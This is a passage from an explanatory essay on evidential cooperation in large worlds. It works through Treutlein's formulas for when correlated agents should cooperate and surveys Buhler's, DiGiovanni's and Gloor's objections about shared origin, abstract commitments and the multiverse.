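One of his examples has two equally likely types of agent. An agent who cooperates produces 2 units for each type, while one who defects produces 3 for her own type and nothing for the other. Cooperating therefore means giving up 1 unit for her own type to provide 2 for the other. Agents of the same type always choose alike, so *s* is 1, and the rule above requires *x* to be greater than 0.5.

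With only one other player, defecting is better even if the two types are perfectly correlated, because it has an expected payoff of 4.5, compared with 4 for cooperating. With ten other players, his formulas make cooperation better once the correlation strength between the types exceeds 0.6. As the number of players grows, this threshold falls towards 0.5, but never below it. The only effect of adding players is to make what you lose directly by cooperating less important.

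Treutlein also considers agents who are confident that others of their own type are correlated with them but doubt that other types are. He finds that doubting whether a type is correlated has the same effect as believing that it is rarer, so his formulas can be used to calculate how quickly the gains shrink as the doubt grows.

He works through two cases in which agents divide their resources between two value systems. In one, value grows with the square root of the resources spent, so four times the resources produce twice the value. In the other, value grows with the logarithm, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount, and each agent has a billion units to spend. If the two value systems are equally common, the formulas imply these gains over a world in which everyone serves only their own values:

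| Correlation with the other value system, compared with one's own | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 41% | 93% |
| One third as strong | 5% | 30% |
| One ninth as strong | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns, cooperating with strangers gains us little once they are much less correlated with us than our own kind are. With logarithmic returns, the gains persist at lower correlations, because an agent who has already spent heavily on one goal gives up very little by spending something on another.

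### When the objection succeeds

Weak correlations do not rule out cooperation, but they can restrict it to trades in which the benefit to others is far larger than the sacrifice. The suffering reducer who can build a flourishing society in his own world gives up 1 unit to provide 100 by the values of agents elsewhere. If the required ratio is 50, he should still do it, but he should refuse a trade that provides only 10 for the same sacrifice. The original near-copy objection is the extreme case in which *x* is exactly zero and no benefit is large enough.

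Weak correlations alone don't rule out trade, though. If *s* and *x* are both 0.01, the required ratio is 1, and any trade whose gains exceed its losses is worth making. Agents who have never heard of superrationality don't change this ratio if they are equally common among those who share our values and those who don't, because they lower *s* and *x* in the same proportion.

Unequal numbers change the required ratio. If agents with the other value system outnumber those with ours by ten to one, the ratio falls from 50 to 5 for us. But it rises to 500 for them if the correlation strengths are the same. They would then have good reason to refuse a trade that looked attractive to us, so we should expect less help from them.

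*s* is an average over everyone who shares our values. That includes near-copies, whose decisions are almost perfectly correlated with ours, and strangers who came to the same values independently. In a large space, near-copies should be far rarer than these strangers. Suppose that for every near-copy, with a correlation strength of 1, there are 999 strangers who share our values and have a correlation strength of 0.01. The average is then about 0.011, and if strangers with other values are also at 0.01, the required ratio is only about 1.1. The ratio would stay near 50 only if strangers who share our values were much more likely to decide as we do than strangers who don't.

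## Whether agents with different values really decide as we do

Trade with agents who have different values is hard to justify if they are much less likely to decide as we do than agents who share our values. Jim Buhler argues that this is the case in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, which he wrote in June 2023 and posted later with a note that it does not necessarily reflect his current views. He accepts that in theory any human should cooperate with correlated agents across a large world, but he denies that this should change anyone's "cause prio", the choice of which problems to work on.

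Buhler's example is Alice, who wants to spend her career preventing suffering on a vast scale. Cooperation should change her plans only if some of the agents correlated with her have different values. She must also be able to find out what those values are and how common they are, or at least find rules of thumb that serve them. Finally, she must know of acts that would serve those values better than what she would have done anyway. Buhler mostly disputes that she could find out what the other agents want, and he begins with how hard it is for two agents' decisions to be correlated.

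### More than a shared decision theory

Buhler agrees with Oesterheld that an agent can accept Alice's decision theory without sharing her values. But he thinks two agents who share a decision theory will decide alike only if they have also received compatible information and process evidence so similarly that the same information would lead them to the same beliefs about whether they are correlated. Two followers of evidential decision theory will choose differently if only one of them has concluded that distant agents resemble her.

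This makes correlation fragile. Alice might respond differently to the same fact depending on her mood, or on the voice and status of the person who tells her. Buhler says he would start by assuming that a distant agent's decision is almost certainly uncorrelated with his. On an ambitious day, he would then look for evidence to the contrary and calculate whether to cooperate. On another day, he would decide that checking wasn't worth his time and defect. Even a slightly different version of him might therefore decide differently.

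One could object that only the agents' beliefs matter, not how they formed them. If two agents follow the same theory, and each believes that the other shares her theory and beliefs, both will cooperate. But their cooperation may be a coincidence. Suppose Alice plays against a program that always cooperates and mistakes it for someone like herself. Both cooperate, but the program would have cooperated even if she had defected, so her reason for cooperating was mistaken.

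The fragility of correlation does not by itself favour agents who share our values, however. Buhler treats correlation as all or nothing, for simplicity. If it comes in degrees, moods and accidents weaken our correlation with everyone, including near-copies. If they weaken it in the same proportion for everyone, the required ratio of benefit to cost doesn't change. Buhler therefore also needs a reason to think that our decisions correlate more strongly with those of agents who share our values.

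### Shared origin and shared values

His reason is that correlated decisions and similar values tend to have a shared origin. If two agents' decisions are correlated, the most likely explanation is that they share genes, experiences or mental architecture, which probably shape their values too. So if Alice learns that an agent's decisions are correlated with hers, she should expect its values to be closer to her own than those of a randomly chosen superrational agent.

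Buhler asks whether Alice after lunch is more likely to be correlated with Alice before lunch or with a random superrational agent who shares no common origin with her. He hopes readers will confidently choose Alice before lunch. He also compares agents to animals. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same traits, produces such close resemblance much less often.

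Oesterheld's example of sadists doesn't rebut this argument. People who accept evidential decision theory may want very different things, but an agent who is similar enough to Alice to decide as she does has probably been shaped by much of what shaped her values.

One weakness of Buhler's comparisons is that they concern individual agents, whereas the value of trade depends on totals. Suppose a near-copy is certain to be correlated with Alice, while a stranger has only a 1-in-10,000 chance. If there are a million strangers for every near-copy, she can expect 100 correlated strangers for every correlated near-copy. Another weakness is that the comparison with animals comes from a planet where all animals have common ancestors, whereas in a very large space almost everyone would be unrelated to us.

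Buhler considers his essay superseded by Anthony DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), which he says makes the same case better. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL can guide humans or early AI systems, and probably even advanced superintelligences. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, the required ratio of benefit to cost, *s*/*x*, is high.

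Pointing to the large number of strangers does not answer this claim, because strangers who arrived at our values independently could also be more correlated with us than other strangers. One possible reason, which may not be DiGiovanni's, is that values affect what an agent thinks about when deciding. Someone considering giving up part of her work against suffering asks how bad the suffering is and how much of it she could prevent. A distant agent with the same aim asks similar questions, but an art lover considering giving up part of her work asks different ones.

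In a later note, DiGiovanni wrote that his argument "basically holds up" but he considered it less important than other topics. He works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which does not currently treat ECL as a research priority.

### One commitment for everyone

Some defenders of ECL reply that agents with different goals and options can still face the same decision if they describe it abstractly enough. Each can ask whether to commit, from now on, to doing her best for the combined values of everyone she cooperates with in this way. The agent who redescribed clapping her hands as giving money did something similar on a small scale. The reply works only if many different agents would naturally think of such a commitment, are able to make it, and are in similar enough situations when they consider it.

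Lukas Gloor, in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, also thinks the answer depends on how abstractly agents view their decisions. He lists many differences between potential partners. For example, their values may be common or rare, and some would have to abandon projects in which they had invested heavily. Agents whose aims conflict with other people's may think about cooperation more, and so discover superrationality sooner. Such differences could affect whether an agent cooperates at all, which would weaken the correlation. But Gloor thinks all these agents could use the same general test, adopting whichever rules would produce the largest gains if everyone chose rules in that way. Different agents following this test would then act differently.

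One critic of the abstract commitment points out that sincerely intending to do something does not make your future self do it. Suppose Alice makes the commitment today, and next year she can do something that is much better for other value systems than for her own. If she does it, it may be because of how she weighs that particular choice at the time. In that case, her act is evidence about agents who face a similar choice, not about everyone who once considered the commitment, so the differences between agents' situations would matter again.

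DiGiovanni discusses the same difficulty in a standard thought experiment. A driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he predicts that she will pay him from a cash machine when they reach town. Before the journey, she would like to be committed to paying, but once she is at the cash machine, she is better off keeping her money. DiGiovanni sees no independent reason to accept rules of rationality that would bind her to her earlier plan.

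Alice could try to bind herself by changing what she wants, for instance by joining a community with different values. The critic is wary of this because Alice might make an irreversible change based on a philosophical argument she later rejects. The more specific her method, the fewer distant agents would face a similar choice, and the method might not produce anything like the full commitment. Even so, the critic thinks the idea of an abstract commitment makes ECL somewhat more plausible.

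The objection is weaker against agents who follow Oesterheld's proposal to act on whatever policy they would have committed to in advance. These agents would keep to the policy when a particular choice arose, so their acts would still be evidence about others who had adopted it. But someone who thinks the traveller should keep her money is unlikely to accept that proposal.

### Helping agents we know little about

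Even a binding commitment to serve the combined values of distant agents achieves little if nobody knows what those values are. Oesterheld acknowledges that it seems impractical to work out whether superrational cooperation favours mass surveillance or the death penalty, and that a critic might say we should consider only our own values because we can never be sure how common any others are. He answers that we don't know how common our own values are either, so giving them all the weight in a compromise is also a guess. He adds that some acts help many value systems, so we can choose those acts without knowing exactly who benefits.

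Buhler doesn't think these guesses are equally reasonable. He says Alice should assume by default that she ought to do what she would have done anyway, partly because there are many more ways to promote something irrelevant than to promote the right thing. He considers several ways in which she might do better:

- **Treat correlated agents as typical.** Buhler accepts that we have some clues about the values of superrational agents in general. But if correlation usually comes from shared origin, the agents correlated with Alice are not a typical sample.
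- **Treat only those with different values as typical.** These agents must also have developed in one of the few ways that lead to deciding as Alice does. He would be very surprised if agents with every other set of values were equally likely to develop in those ways.
- **Work out how such agents develop.** Alice could try to predict which histories produce correlated agents, and what those agents want. Buhler thinks this would take simulations so accurate that they would probably cost more than she could gain from trade.

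These difficulties matter most if Alice wants a precise compromise. Gloor instead suggests a rule of thumb under which she would help other cooperators considerably when this requires little sacrifice, and would not harm them for small gains. Buhler doubts that Alice would find any obvious opportunities to do even this.

How good agents must be at helping each other depends on how large the benefit must be relative to what they give up. Distant agents who resemble us are probably about as good at helping us as we are at helping them. Suppose that only a fraction *h* of attempts to help succeed, and that the failures do no harm. The expected benefit then falls from *b* to *hb*. If an agent gives up 1 unit to provide 100, and the expected benefit must be more than 50 times what the agent gives up, more than half of the attempts must succeed. If the required multiple is 1.1, a success rate just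 above 1% is enough.

Acts that help many value systems may still neglect unusual ones. Gloor imagines Straightforwardists, whose priorities most cooperators share, and Complicatedists, who gain little from popular projects. A Straightforwardist might decide that everyone should do whatever benefits the most value systems. She believes this is a general rule, but she was drawn to it because it suits her, and Complicatedists have no such reason to adopt it. Gloor calls this mistake "superrationalizing". It is a less obvious version of Dennis's rule that everyone except Dennis should cooperate.

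A Complicatedist can also make a mistake by putting all her effort into a popular project and trusting that someone elsewhere will notice that her values need help. If she never checks whether she could help others with unusual values, she should expect that the agents who could help her won't check either.

Lukas Finnveden is more optimistic in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*. He tentatively estimates that ECL makes such interventions perhaps 1.5 to 10 times as important. That increase could change Alice's plans, but only if the interventions were already fairly valuable by her own standards.

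### A small share of a vast number

Buhler concedes in a footnote that the gains from trade might be fairly large even if only a tiny share of correlated agents had different values, as long as the total number was enormous or infinite. Whether this is true depends on the threshold for worthwhile trades.

If correlation is all or nothing, as Buhler assumes, Alice gains from cooperating only if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds the number of correlated agents who share her values divided by the number who don't. If one in 1,000 has different values, the benefit must be more than 999 times the cost. With a benefit of 100 units and a cost of 1, for every partner who provides Alice with 100 units, 999 correlated agents who share her values each give up 1 unit of what she wants. She ends up worse off, and a larger population multiplies her loss.

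More agents help only if a trade is already worthwhile. When returns are logarithmic, some trade is always worthwhile, because the first resources spent on a neglected goal achieve so much. If one correlated agent in 1,000 has different values, extending Treutlein's logarithmic example gives a gain of about 0.06%. Across an enormous number of agents, this adds up to a huge amount, so Buhler's concession is correct in that case. But the gain disappears if the agents need more than about 1.3% of everyone's resources to work out how to help one another.

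Uncertainty about the share of correlated agents with different values makes trade easier to justify. Suppose Alice thinks it equally likely that one in 1,000 has different values or that half do, and that the total number of correlated agents is the same in either case. She should expect about a quarter to have different values, which lowers the required ratio from 999 to about 3. Buhler mentions that Treutlein proposed a wager in favour of assuming that such partners exist, but that Gloor raised objections that seemed compelling.

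### Where such partners might live

Of the different kinds of multiverse, the argument from shared origin is strongest for Everett branches that split from ours recently, although this is an inference that Buhler does not work out. Someone whose branch separated from Alice's this morning has her genes, memories and aims, so the two have almost nothing to trade.

Branches that split centuries ago may contain better partners. Their inhabitants could be humans with brains like ours but different upbringings, cultures and values. Alice's birth depended on many accidents, so only a tiny share of those branches would contain anyone very like her. If human reasoning varies less than human values do, these people's decisions could be correlated with ours even though they want different things. But a common species may not be enough, since Hofstadter's friends also had an era and a social circle in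 common and still chose differently.

If Tegmark is right that distant space contains every course of events found in other branches, an infinite space would contain such people too. But most distant agents would have no human-like history and could resemble us only through convergence. This is easy to imagine in arithmetic, where careful aliens would get the same answers as we do, whatever their biology or values. If careful reasoners also converge on whether to cooperate, strangers' decisions could be correlated with ours whatever they value, and the required ratio would be close to 1.

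If the decision depends on moods and accidents, as Buhler believes, the few near-copies could matter more than all the strangers. Suppose that for every near-copy, with a correlation strength of 1, there are 999 strangers who share our values, each with a correlation strength of one in a million. The average correlation strength among agents who share our values is then about 0.001. If strangers with other values also have a correlation strength of one in a million, the required ratio is about 1,000.

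A finite space that held strangers but no near-copies would avoid this problem. If strangers who shared our values and strangers who didn't both had a one-in-a-million correlation with us, a trade that provided 10 units for every unit given up would be worthwhile once each group had about 110,000 members. DiGiovanni's argument would still be a problem in such a space if the strangers who shared our values were much more correlated with us than the others.
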